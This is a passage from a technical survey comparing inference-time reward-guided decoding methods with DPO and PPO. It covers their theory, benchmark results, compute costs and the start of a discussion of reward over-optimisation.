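Best-of-K nearly solves the KL objective in the example with A and B, although it isn't designed to. Best-of-6 returns the good A answer 82% of the time, with an expected reward of 5.64 and a KL of 0.79. This puts its objective value within 0.005 of the optimum, closer than any of the inexact token-level scores. Blockwise CD with K = 6 and blocks of one token would choose B 98% of the time, because it ranks the candidates by mean value before the ending is known.

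*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) explains why this happens. It proves that any method that nearly matches the optimal trade-off between reward and KL must sample from nearly the same distribution as π_opt. If a method's KL from π_ref is no larger than π_opt's and its expected reward is at most ε lower, then its KL divergence from π_opt is at most ε/β.

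They then show that best-of-K approaches the optimal curve as answers get longer, if K grows as e^D, where D is the KL divergence allowed. They assume that the model draws each token independently and that an answer's reward is the sum of separate rewards for its tokens, so only the proportions of the different tokens matter. The great majority of answers that reach a given high reward have nearly the same proportions, which are the ones π_opt favours. With three kinds of token and K = 3, the average proportions were already very close to the optimum for answers of ten tokens.

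The assumptions also remove the difference between the token-level methods. If future tokens do not depend on past ones, the future reward has the same distribution after every prefix of a given length, so the mean and soft values of those prefixes all differ by the same constant. Tokenwise CD would then sample from π_opt exactly. The theorem therefore helps explain why best-of-K does well, but it does not imply that best-of-K is better than CD on real text, where early words affect what can follow.

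*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence still holds when tokens come from a Markov chain, in which each token depends on recent ones, and the reward splits into local parts. It measures closeness by the KL divergence per token, which is a looser standard than the KL divergence over whole answers. If the total divergence grew with the square root of the answer's length, the divergence per token would still approach zero, even though the two distributions would be drifting apart.

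Best-of-K needs about K = e^D samples to reach a KL divergence of D, which limits how far it can go in practice. A KL of 2 takes about 7 samples, a KL of 5 about 150, and a KL of 10 about 22,000. A DPO model can reach any of these divergences with one sample per query, and a token-level decoder can reach them by increasing λ, but neither is certain to end up as close to π_opt as best-of-K.

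## Head-to-head experiments on quality

Theory does not settle which method gives better answers, and experimental results conflict. DPO scored below the unsteered model in one test and matched the best guided decoder in another. Blockwise CD clearly beat DPO when the reward was answer length, but later papers that tested only tokenwise CD ranked it near the bottom. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team trained its DPO model and which version of CD it ran.

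| Study | Steered models | DPO baseline | CD version | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | PaLM 2-XXS | Online, several settings | Tokenwise and blockwise | Answer length; PaLM 2-L |
| Khanov and colleagues | OPT-1.3B | Offline, one setting | None | The steering reward model |
| Rashid and colleagues | GPT2-large, Llama 2 7B, Zephyr 7B | Offline, no sweep reported | Tokenwise | A separate reward model; GPT-4 |
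| *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* | Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, Zephyr 7B | Offline, no sweep reported | Tokenwise | A separate reward model; GPT-4 |

Each of these papers introduced one of the decoders that it tested: CD, ARGS, PARGS and FaRMA respectively.

### Answer length

Mudgal and colleagues first used a reward with no modelling error, the logarithm of the answer's length. Under this reward, π_opt multiplies the probability of an answer of T tokens by T^λ, up to a constant. If one answer is twice as long as another, its odds against the shorter one double at λ = 1 and quadruple at λ = 2.

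The comparison was fair to online DPO, because the baseline was trained several times on Reddit conversations, with different regularisation strengths and learning rates. Its results therefore form a curve over roughly the same range of KL divergence as those of controlled decoding.

Tokenwise CD, with either scorer, produced longer answers at a given KL than DPO, PPO or IPO (identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO with extra regularisation). Blockwise CD-Q produced even longer answers, and with K = 6 it matched best-of-K with K = 50. Both forms of CD beat DPO even though the KL measurements put them at a disadvantage.

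Blockwise CD has another advantage in that it samples K blocks for every block it keeps, while DPO writes one answer. To even this out, Mudgal and colleagues gave DPO best-of-K sampling with the same K. Blockwise CD-Q stayed ahead at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. They suggest that blockwise CD is strictly better than DPO even on a fixed budget, but the experiment covers only length, so it doesn't support a claim that broad.

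Length may be a reward that suits CD unusually well, because the scorer mostly has to predict how soon the answer will end. That is probably much easier than predicting whether a person will like the answer. CD-Q also learns from the actual lengths, while online DPO may learn only which of two answers is longer.

### Helpful and harmless dialogue

Mudgal and colleagues then replaced length with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless pairs, and used PaLM 2-L to compare each method's answers with those of the unsteered model. Tokenwise CD lost most of its lead and hardly improved on the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise CD improved substantially with either scorer, but neither version matched best-of-K. Mudgal and colleagues report that blockwise CD-Q beats PPO and IPO by a wide margin, but they do not make the same claim about DPO.

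The weaker scorer is a likely reason for the gap between the two forms of CD. It picks the preferred finished answer only 63% of the time. It probably has great difficulty ranking two prefixes that differ in one token, and more information to use when the candidates differ in a block of 32 tokens.

Rashid and colleagues and the FaRMA paper also tested dialogue on the Anthropic data. Both measured average reward with a different reward model from the one that guided their own method:

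| Method | Llama 2 7B, 100 prompts | Pythia 2.8B, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −1.42 | 1.18 |
| Tokenwise CD | −1.08 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | −0.97 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | −0.88 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | – | 1.80 |
| DPO | −0.79 | 1.73 |
| PPO | – | 1.92 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.17 | – |

The standard errors run from 0.12 to 0.31, and the two columns use different judges, so scores can only be compared within a column. On Llama 2, DPO's reward-model score is 0.09 higher than PARGS's, which is far too little to separate them. The difference was much larger when GPT-4 judged the answers, with DPO winning 59% of comparisons, PARGS winning 27%, and the rest tied.

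The significance tests deserve little weight because their p-values are hard to reconcile with the averages. Rashid and colleagues tested whether PARGS earned higher rewards than each rival and obtained p = 0.99 against DPO, which would be evidence for DPO in a one-sided test. But the same test gave only 0.89 against best-of-10, whose lead over PARGS is more than ten times as large as DPO's.

On Pythia, FaRMA leads DPO by 0.07, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, so the two are indistinguishable. Most neighbouring rows in that column are also indistinguishable from each other.

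The FaRMA paper also tested CARDS, a reward-guided method that keeps sampling until the text reaches a reward threshold. On dialogue, CARDS scored 1.92, level with PPO. However, the threshold was DPO's average reward, so CARDS was unlikely to score much higher than DPO. With a threshold of 4.25, CARDS scored 2.81, the highest dialogue score in the paper and more than a point above DPO, but it took much longer to generate text.

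The score may overstate the quality of CARDS's answers. The paper says that the judge differs from FaRMA's own scorer, but not whether it also guided the other decoders. The reward can also miss flaws like those in one published CARDS answer. Asked for a guide to being morally good, CARDS replied with a question and then switched to a passage about an HIV protein. FaRMA's answer to the same prompt was fluent but recommended a book, *The Ethics of Autonomy*, that it wrongly attributed to John Rawls.

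### Summaries

DPO's results vary most on summaries of Reddit posts. Mudgal and colleagues did not include DPO in this test. They compared blockwise CD-Q with IPO, and CD-Q won, although neither matched best-of-K. Rashid and colleagues and the FaRMA paper both included DPO and PPO, with 100 prompts each. Because their reward scales differ, the table also gives each method's improvement over the unsteered model as a share of PPO's improvement:

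| Method | GPT2-large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Tokenwise CD | 0.32 (17%) | 1.15 (16%) |
| ARGS | 1.57 (67%) | 1.46 (45%) |
| PARGS | 2.36 (98%) | 1.56 (54%) |
| FaRMA | – | 2.05 (100%) |
| DPO | 0.81 (37%) | 2.08 (103%) |
| PPO | 2.41 | 2.05 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 (92%) | – |

With GPT2-large, DPO achieves about a third of PPO's gain and PARGS nearly all of it. With Llama 3.2, DPO achieves all of PPO's gain and PARGS about half. These shares are rough, particularly in the second column, where PPO's gain of 1.07 has a standard error of 0.23. But sampling error cannot plausibly explain how much DPO's share differs between the two models.

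The two experiments differed in several ways. Llama 3.2 1B is a much newer model than GPT2-large. Rashid and colleagues guided GPT2-large's decoding with DeBERTa, a separate text-classification model, while the FaRMA paper built its reward model from Llama 3.2 itself. The DPO learning rate also fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. No experiment tests these differences one at a time, so the cause of DPO's recovery remains unknown.

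GPT-4 also preferred PARGS to DPO on the GPT2-large summaries, by 59% to 40%. If it judged the same 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so this is modest evidence for PARGS. It preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of cases and to CD in 75%. For Llama 3.2, the FaRMA paper plots win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against generation time. The paper describes FaRMA as competitive and acknowledges that DPO and PPO perform well, though their training takes more resources.

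With λ = 1.5 and 10 candidate tokens, PARGS gets an average reward of 2.36 in the paper's main comparison and 3.88 in its sensitivity test on the same task. The two tests probably used different prompts or different judges. The difference is as large as the gap between PARGS and DPO, so comparing scores from different tables is unreliable, even within one paper.

The summaries show how weak the small models are. The FaRMA paper prints seven machine-written summaries of a post in which a woman says she is always the one to suggest plans with her boyfriend. Five of them, including those from FaRMA, DPO, ARGS and CD, state at some point that the boyfriend suggests the plans. Only the PPO and best-of-K summaries avoid this mistake. This is a single example, but a reward gap of a few tenths means little if both summaries get the main fact wrong.

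### Two suspect DPO baselines

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS, PPO and DPO on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of 349,000 training comparisons. All three started from the same fine-tuned OPT-1.3B model. ARGS averaged a reward of 5.98, PPO 5.88 and DPO 5.65.

The comparison scored answers with the same reward model that steered ARGS, which gives ARGS an advantage. Even so, ARGS scored only 0.33 higher than DPO, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 58% on the Bradley-Terry scale. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as PPO in 72% of cases, but was not used to compare ARGS with DPO.

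The same paper shows how much self-judging can matter. In its main test, with LLaMA 7B, ARGS outscored ordinary top-k sampling by 1.40 under the steering reward model. An answer that outscored another by that much would be expected to win 80% of the time. GPT-4 compared the two methods on 300 prompts and rated ARGS better or equal in only 54% of cases. Variation in scores between answers brings the expected win rate closer to 50%, but part of the gain in reward probably did not reflect better answers.

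The DPO model in the OPT test also looks defective. Khanov and colleagues measured diversity by multiplying the shares of distinct two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in an answer. ARGS scored 0.322, PPO 0.247 and DPO 0.096. The cube roots of these scores imply that about 69% of sequences were distinct for ARGS, 63% for PPO and 46% for DPO. More than half of the sequences in a typical DPO answer therefore repeated earlier ones, which makes this model a poor representative of DPO, whatever the cause.

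DPO did even worse in Rashid and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, with Zephyr 7B as the language model. It averaged −0.57, compared with −0.18 for the unsteered model, −0.04 for CD, 0.01 for ARGS, 0.21 for PARGS and 1.15 for best-of-10. DPO scored about 2.6 standard errors below the unsteered model, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

PARGS also beat this DPO model in GPT-4's evaluation, by 65% to 28%, and in 20 blind comparisons by people, with 12 wins, 5 ties and 3 losses. In one published example, a user asks how the Monkey King fought a vampire, and the DPO model answers only that he did so in *Journey to the West*. These results confirm that the DPO model was bad, but they don't show that PARGS would beat a well-trained one. The paper lists DPO training settings for the summary and dialogue models but not for this one.

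The FaRMA paper repeated the task with a supervised fine-tuned version of Zephyr 7B and 50 prompts. This time DPO raised the average from −1.62 to −1.22 instead of lowering it, though the improvement is only about one standard error. FaRMA reached −1.20.

### Unequal tuning

A guided decoder takes less compute to tune than DPO, because changing λ requires generating new answers but not retraining the model. The papers also report more tuning for guided decoders than for DPO. Khanov and colleagues chose ARGS's guidance strength and number of candidates by validation reward, but list a single DPO configuration, with β = 0.1. Rashid and colleagues tried five guidance strengths and three candidate counts for PARGS on summaries. Their table of DPO settings has one column per task and omits β, as does the table in the FaRMA paper.

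The learning rate may explain why DPO's results vary. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, DPO repeated itself in the OPT test and did poorly on the GPT2-large summaries, but it did well in the FaRMA paper at a tenth of that rate. However, Rashid and colleagues also used the higher rate for dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred DPO to PARGS by two to one. A rate that works well for one model may work badly for another, so each baseline needs its own learning-rate search.

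The two later papers also trained DPO with LoRA, which learns small matrices added to the network and leaves the original weights fixed. This saves memory but restricts the changes training can make. LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, since DPO trained with LoRA matched PPO on summaries.

Researchers can reuse settings that others have already tested instead of running a new search, as Xu and colleagues did for GenARM on the Tulu 2 models.

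Only one of the four studies, by Mudgal and colleagues, compared DPO with guided decoding at matched KL. The other three, which use offline DPO, do not plot reward against KL, so their results do not show whether a method achieved higher reward at the same distance from the reference model or only by moving further from it.

Mudgal and colleagues also used an online DPO baseline, while the other three studies trained DPO on fixed human comparisons. The preference data for the Llama 3.2 summaries, for example, dates from 2020, years before the model existed. This mismatch can weaken DPO, as explained earlier, but DPO still equalled PPO on this summarisation task, so old data is not enough to explain its failures elsewhere. Careful tuning does not always make DPO competitive either, since Mudgal and colleagues' online runs still lost to blockwise CD on length.

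### CD without its strongest version

CD came last among the guided decoders in every table above, but the version tested was tokenwise. Rashid and colleagues used CD-FUDGE throughout, noting that it performs similarly to CD-Q. Their reason covers how the scorer is trained but not how the decoder uses it. In Mudgal and colleagues' own dialogue test, blockwise selection produced the large gain with either scorer. The FaRMA paper reports an average of 60 language-model calls and 603 scorer calls for each CD summary. That is about ten scorer calls per token, which matches tokenwise decoding with ten candidates, so this paper did not test the blockwise form either.

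Tokenwise CD gained 17% and 16% of PPO's improvement on the two summary tasks and 8% on Pythia dialogue. These weak results are consistent with those of Mudgal and colleagues, who introduced CD and also found that the tokenwise version added little when the reward was human preference. There is almost nothing about blockwise CD in the later papers.

The omission matters because best-of-10, the method most similar to blockwise CD in these tests, did very well. Its reward was 1.05 higher than that of PARGS on Llama 2 dialogue and 0.94 higher on UltraFeedback. Rashid and colleagues chose among the ten answers with a reward model, which may have inflated the reward if the same model also scored the results. But GPT-4 also preferred best-of-10 to PARGS, by 53% to 36% on dialogue and 52% to 29% on UltraFeedback. The FaRMA paper left out best-of-K on the grounds that CARDS had already shown higher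 rewards more efficiently. Its main tables therefore lack the baseline that had beaten every other method in two of the group's three earlier tests.

### A newer claim to surpass DPO

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, argue that guided decoding fell short because its token scores were poor. Their method steers a large frozen "patient" model with a smaller "doctor" model. To get token scores, they prompt the patient in two ways, once to be helpful and accurate and once to leave out important information. They then take existing answers from a preference dataset and compute, for each token,

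Δ = |log π_helpful(token) − log π_unhelpful(token)|.

A large Δ marks a token that separates the two behaviours. The method divides Δ by its average over the answer, maps the result to between 0 and 1 with a tanh function, and sets small values to zero. With a tanh temperature of 1, a token with an average Δ scores 0.76 and a token with a tenth of the average scores 0.10. Scores are positive in preferred answers and negative in rejected ones.

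The doctor then learns from these scores. Its main loss covers every span of consecutive tokens in an answer, and ties the span's probability to the ratio between the values of the prefixes that end where the span starts and where it finishes. A 100-token answer contains 5,050 such spans, while an ordinary preference pair provides one label for two complete answers.

The number overstates how independent the extra signal is, because all the stretches draw on the same token scores. Those scores also share a weakness with PARGS. The sign comes from the label of the whole answer, and Δ does not show which of the two prompts makes the token more likely. Suppose a rejected answer contains a correct and useful fact that the helpful prompt makes much more likely. The fact's tokens get a large Δ and a negative sign, so the method penalises them.

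Shen and colleagues state in their abstract that LLMdoctor "even surpasses" full fine-tuning methods such as DPO, but in their introduction they say more cautiously that it matches or exceeds training-time approaches. Such a claim depends on how good the DPO model used for comparison is. In two papers by largely the same authors, DPO scored well below PARGS on Reddit summaries in the first and well above it in the second.

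### Findings that recur across teams

The most widely supported finding is that best-of-K performs well. It matched or beat every guided decoder in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments on length, dialogue and summaries, and it won two of Rashid and colleagues' three tasks under both of their judges. Both teams also found only small gains from tokenwise CD when the reward came from a preference model.

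ARGS achieved a higher average reward than unsteered generation in all the preference tests, including those by rival authors. It slightly outscored PPO in its inventors' test, but achieved only 67%, 45% and 31% of PPO's gain in the three later comparisons that included both. PARGS achieved 98% of PPO's gain on summaries in the paper that introduced it, but only 54% in the paper that introduced FaRMA. Even without misconduct, a method's first published result is likely to be among its better ones, because people know their own method best, tune it most and tend to choose tasks that suit it.

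Neither DPO nor guided decoding consistently beats the other in this way. In the FaRMA paper, the average rewards of FaRMA and DPO were within 0.07 of each other on all three tasks, but the samples were too small to show that the methods perform equally well. With 100 prompts, the difference between two average rewards has a standard error of about 0.23. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 at two standard errors would take about 2,200 prompts per method, or fewer if the analysis pairs the answers by prompt.

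The models are also small and old. Apart from PaLM 2-XXS, the steered models in the four detailed comparisons had at most 7 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama 3.2 1B, dates from 2024. These experiments therefore do not show how the methods would rank on a current large model. Such a model makes fewer of the basic mistakes seen in the Reddit summaries, so a scorer would have to recognise finer differences between mostly good answers.

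## Measured costs of training and generation

Neither DPO nor guided decoding consistently produces better text, so the choice may depend on compute. DPO's extra computation all happens during training, and the tuned model then generates text as fast as the original. Guided decoding needs a scorer. Training it can take much less compute than DPO, but running it adds computation at every token. Which method uses less compute overall depends mainly on the scorer's size, how often the decoder calls it and how much text the model will generate.

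A method can need more computation or memory, or make the user wait longer. Scoring ten candidate tokens takes ten times the arithmetic of scoring one, but a graphics processor (GPU) can often score them at the same time, so the delay may hardly change.

### What guidance adds to each token

Khanov and colleagues give the work for one guided token as one pass through the language model plus k passes through the reward model. A pass takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. If the scorer has a fraction s of the language model's parameters, guided decoding therefore takes

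1 + k·s

times the work of plain decoding. With k = 10, that is 11 times for a scorer as large as the language model and 1.5 times for one a twentieth of the size. The formula assumes that the scorer keeps its earlier calculations and processes only the new token in each pass.

Rashid and colleagues calculated how much computation guidance adds in PARGS, using DeBERTa as the scorer and ten candidates. It adds 4.3 times the base computation with GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times with Llama 2 7B, which is about 20 times the size of the scorer. They calculated that best-of-10 adds 9 times the base computation for any model, since the model generates nine more answers.

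These figures are calculated, not timed, and they leave out work on both sides. Best-of-10 also has to score its ten answers, which takes about as many scorer operations as scoring ten candidates at each position. That raises its overhead to about 13 with GPT2-large and 9.5 with Llama 2. The omission for PARGS is much larger because DeBERTa processes text in both directions. Each new token changes the calculations for all the earlier ones, so DeBERTa has to process the whole prefix again for every candidate. At a prefix length of 100 tokens, the overhead with Llama 2 would be about 47 times the base computation instead of 0.47. A GPU can do most of this processing in parallel, so the delay would grow far less, but the extra computation would still use capacity on a busy server.

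Measured times vary widely. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding with OPT-2.7B and k = 10. Their OPT tests used reward models of 125 million and 350 million parameters, for which the formula predicts 1.5 and 2.3 times the work, so the timing is plausible. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, the main scorers were as large as the language models, and ARGS was far slower:

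| Method | Language-model calls per summary | Scorer calls per summary | Minutes for 100 summaries | Minutes for 50 dialogue answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | one per token | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 | 5 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 | 20 |
| Tokenwise CD | 60 | 603 | 29 | 27 |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 | 31 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 | 26 |

Each summary took about 19 seconds with ARGS, 3 with FaRMA and just over 1 with DPO, which was as fast as the unsteered model. ARGS took about 16 times as long as the unsteered model, while the formula predicts 11. Rounding accounts for some of the difference, because the unsteered model's total time, reported as 2 minutes, could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. On UltraFeedback, where the runs were longer, ARGS took 48 minutes, FaRMA 11 and DPO 5. ARGS therefore took about 10 times as long as DPO, which is closer to the prediction.

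All five guided decoders averaged 26 to 30 milliseconds per call on the summaries, even though CARDS mostly calls the language model and ARGS mostly calls the scorer. The total time therefore depended almost entirely on the number of calls, which suggests that the software scored the ten candidates one after another. Scoring them together would probably have made ARGS, PARGS and CD much faster and narrowed FaRMA's lead.

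In the FaRMA paper, halving the size of the scorer also cut the time for the dialogue test from 5 minutes to 3, but the answers received a lower reward.

### One scorer call per token, or ten

Mudgal and colleagues count one scorer call per token for tokenwise CD, while the FaRMA paper counts k. Both counts are correct because they refer to different networks. The scorer Mudgal and colleagues describe returns values for the whole vocabulary at once, while the one used for the CD runs in the table reads each candidate separately.

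The 29 minutes therefore do not fairly measure CD as its inventors describe it. With a vocabulary-wide scorer of the same size, CD should take about as long as FaRMA. It is less certain that CD would steer equally well, since Han and colleagues found such a scorer hard to train for Value Augmented Sampling.

The vocabulary-wide design can also reduce delay. Its scorer needs only the prefix, so it can run on a second GPU while the language model processes the same prefix. A scorer that takes candidates as input has to wait until the language model has produced them. GenARM's reward model can also run in parallel with the language model.

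For a 96-token answer with K = 4 and blocks of 32 tokens, blockwise CD generates 384 tokens and calls the scorer 12 times. Each call scores a whole block, so the scorer processes all 384 tokens. If the scorer is as large as the language model, the total computation is 8 times that of plain decoding. But scoring a finished block takes much less time than generating one, and the four candidate blocks can be generated in parallel. The user waits for 32 tokens before seeing any text, compared with 96 for best-of-4.

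Mudgal and colleagues judge blockwise CD and best-of-K to have similar throughput (the amount of text a server can produce in a given time) at the same K. Blockwise CD generates less text because it needs a smaller K. In their length experiment, replacing best-of-50 with blockwise CD at K = 6 cut the amount of text generated by a factor of about 8.

### Training time and memory

A reward model is simpler to train than a DPO model of the same size, because DPO also has to run the reference model on every answer. The FaRMA paper says that reward models are cheaper to train even at equal size, but its own training times don't support this once the number of GPUs is taken into account:

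| Training run | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS reward model | 360 | 516 | 512 |
| FaRMA reward model | 280 | 440 | 356 |
| DPO with LoRA | 150 | 152 | 223 |

The figures are in GPU-minutes, the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs. All runs within a column used the same type of GPU. DPO had the longest running time, at 150 minutes for summaries compared with 70 for FaRMA, but it used one GPU while FaRMA used four.

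The comparison favours DPO in two ways. Four GPUs are rarely four times as fast as one, and the paper lists LoRA for DPO but not for FaRMA. Still, in these particular set-ups DPO needs less compute both to train and to run, so for a single model and reward FaRMA's total compute would stay higher however much the model was used.

Guided decoding has a clearer advantage in training when the scorer is small. Rashid and colleagues trained their DeBERTa scorer for summaries in about two hours on four GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. Training time grew in proportion to the number of prefixes, from one hour for a sample the size of the original dataset to three hours for one three times that size.

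Memory often matters more than time for people with modest hardware. As a rough rule, training all of a model's weights with the standard Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 GPU can hold. DPO needs another 14 GB for the reference model. Training a scorer with 350 million parameters takes under 6 GB. LoRA removes most of this difference because it keeps gradients and averages only for the small matrices it adds. Switching those matrices off recovers the reference model, so DPO no longer needs a second copy.

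During generation, DPO needs less memory than methods that also load a scorer. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. A scorer of the same size doubles that, and one a twentieth of the size adds 0.7 GB. These figures exclude the key-value cache, which blockwise CD and best-of-K must keep for K continuations at once.

### When DPO becomes cheaper

We can roughly estimate how much text a model must generate before DPO's savings during generation offset its extra training compute. For a language model with N parameters, a common rule of thumb is that training takes 6N operations per token, 2N to run the model forward and 4N to compute the gradients. DPO also runs the reference model forward, which adds 2N, so training on D tokens takes 8ND operations. Training a scorer of the same size takes 6ND.

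DPO therefore starts 2ND operations behind. If guidance needs one extra pass per token, it costs 2N operations for each token generated, and the two routes have cost the same after D generated tokens. Other scorers move this point a long way:

| Scorer | Training operations saved | Extra operations per generated token | DPO is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size N, ten calls per token | 2ND | 20N | 0.1D tokens |
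| Size N, one call per token | 2ND | 2N | D tokens |
| Size N/20, ten calls per token | 7.7ND | N | 7.7D tokens |
| Size N/20, one call per token | 7.7ND | 0.1N | 77D tokens |

If each of the 170,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset contains about 600 tokens, D is roughly 100 million. At 100 tokens per answer, DPO uses less total compute after 100,000 answers in the first row, a million in the second, 7.7 million in the third and 77 million in the last. A popular assistant could generate a million answers in a day, while a research project might never generate that many.

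The estimate covers an ARGS-type reward model that learns from the same pairs as DPO. CD takes more compute to train because its scorer usually learns from rollouts, which are answers generated by the reference model for training. Generating D tokens takes 2ND operations, scoring them with a reward model of the same size takes another 2ND, and training the prefix scorer takes 6ND. The total is 10ND even if the reward model already exists, so at equal size offline DPO uses less compute from the first answer onward. CD-Q avoids generating rollouts by using existing answers, but still has to run the reference model on them. The online DPO baseline of Mudgal and colleagues also generates its own training answers, so both methods use compute for this step in their comparison.

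LoRA also moves the break-even point. It skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which cuts the compute for DPO to about 6ND, the same as for a scorer of equal size trained without LoRA. If the scorer also uses LoRA, the original gap of 2ND returns. But if DPO needs five training runs to find good settings and the scorer needs only one, the break-even point in the second row rises from D to 17D.

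Counting operations also treats them all as equally fast. Training processes thousands of tokens at a time and keeps a GPU busy, but to generate a single answer, the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for every token. An operation therefore takes much longer during generation unless the server batches many requests together. So DPO starts to save GPU time earlier than the table suggests, especially on a lightly used server, and earlier still if the scorer cannot reuse its previous calculations, as with DeBERTa.

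### A test at equal throughput

Mudgal and colleagues also compared the methods on an equal budget in the length experiment by sampling K answers from the DPO model and keeping the longest, and blockwise CD-Q still outperformed DPO. They varied CD's block length to change the amount of steering at each K.

The budget includes the text that each language model generates, but not the computation used for scoring. When the reward is length, best-of-K only has to count tokens, while CD needs a prefix scorer. In this experiment, the prefix scorer was the same size as the language model, so CD used about twice as many operations. A stricter test would compare CD at K = 4 with DPO at K = 8. The difference in computation would be smaller for a reward such as helpfulness, where best-of-K also needs a neural network to score its answers.

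### Calling the scorer less often

CARDS makes fewer scorer calls by applying its reward threshold to short segments of text instead of scoring single tokens. In the FaRMA paper's summary test, it needed 33 scorer calls per answer instead of about 600, but it made 305 language-model calls because it discarded so much text. Its total number of calls and its time were both about half those of ARGS.

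How much time CARDS saves depends on its reward threshold. Raising the threshold from 2.08 to 4.25 increased the time for 100 summaries from 17 minutes to 45, longer than ARGS took, and raising it to 8.5 increased the time to 78 minutes. On dialogue, raising it from 4.25 to 8.5 more than doubled the time, from 50 minutes to 110, while the average reward fell. Average rewards stayed well below 8.5, so much of the extra sampling was probably wasted. A rival team ran these tests, and CARDS's own developers might have tuned it better.

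Another approach is to guide only the tokens where the language model is uncertain. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. The decoder already has the probabilities, so checking the entropy takes almost no extra computation. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the decoder scores the top candidates and adjusts their probabilities as usual. Otherwise, it samples from the unsteered model. The paper also tested choosing tokens at random, by their position in the answer, or by the model's attention patterns, and found entropy the most reliable. It reports the best balance of quality and computation when the decoder steers 20% to 80% of tokens.

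With a scorer of the same size and k = 10, steering every token takes 11 times as much computation as plain decoding. Steering 20% of tokens takes about 3.8 times as much. Per token, that averages one language-model pass, two scorer passes for steering, and 0.8 of a scorer pass for unsteered tokens, which the scorer must process before it can score later ones. Steering 80% takes 9.2 times as much. A vocabulary-wide scorer processes each token only once however many are steered, so steering fewer tokens reduces the number of separate calls, and therefore the delay, but hardly changes the number of operations.

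The same paper combines sparse steering with best-of-N, another name for best-of-K, and claims that the combination needs between a sixth and a third as many language-model passes for the same quality. The value model is as large as the language model it steers. If the count leaves out the value model's passes, the true saving in computation is smaller.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) presents GGRO, which also intervenes where entropy is high but uses the reward model to propose a token rather than to rank the language model's candidates. GGRO computes how the reward would change if the tokens changed and uses this gradient to choose a "nudging" token. It inserts the token, and the language model continues until the next high-entropy point. GGRO can repeat this several times for the same segment and keep the version with the highest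 reward.

Lin and Zhang describe the additional computation as minimal, which is more plausible when compared with best-of-64, one of their baselines, than with plain decoding. Each retry regenerates the segment, and computing a gradient takes more work and memory than computing a score. The overhead therefore depends heavily on how many uncertain points the threshold selects and how many retries each one gets.

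### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the output distribution. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts some of them and replaces the first one it rejects. Mudgal and colleagues suggest combining this with controlled decoding but leave that to future work.

Blockwise CD should be the easiest guided method to combine with speculative decoding. It draws its blocks from the unmodified reference model, so it can use any faster way of sampling from that model without other changes. A DPO model can also use standard speculative decoding, although a draft model that matched the original model may match the fine-tuned one less well.

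Tokenwise guidance is harder to speed up because the large model's probabilities are no longer the target, so the decoder also needs the scorer's values at every drafted position. A vocabulary-wide scorer can supply them all in one pass, but a scorer that reads candidates separately needs k evaluations at each position. Strong guidance also causes more drafted tokens to be rejected. In the earlier bleach example, guidance at λ = 1.5 raised the chance of "No" from 33% to 62%. At that position, the decoder would accept only 71% of tokens from a draft model that matched the unsteered model perfectly, compared with 100% without guidance.

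## Tests of over-optimisation and side effects

A developer can steer a model harder by raising λ in guided decoding or lowering β in DPO. Over-optimisation occurs when, beyond some point, the answers get worse even though the reward model's score keeps rising. Strong steering can also make answers repetitive, pull them off topic or lead the model to refuse harmless requests. Researchers have studied over-optimisation in detail for best-of-K and reinforcement learning, but much less evenly for DPO and token-level guidance.

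### The curve for best-of-K and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues devised the standard test, in which a gold reward model grades the answers and weaker proxy reward models steer them. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers steered a 1.2-billion-parameter language model by PPO or best-of-K and plotted both scores against KL divergence. As KL increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

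With d = √KL, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-K,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so best-of-K loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak. Reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-K does best at a KL of 6.25, which takes roughly 1,400 samples, and is no better than the unsteered model at a KL of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-K formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

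Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from steering, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

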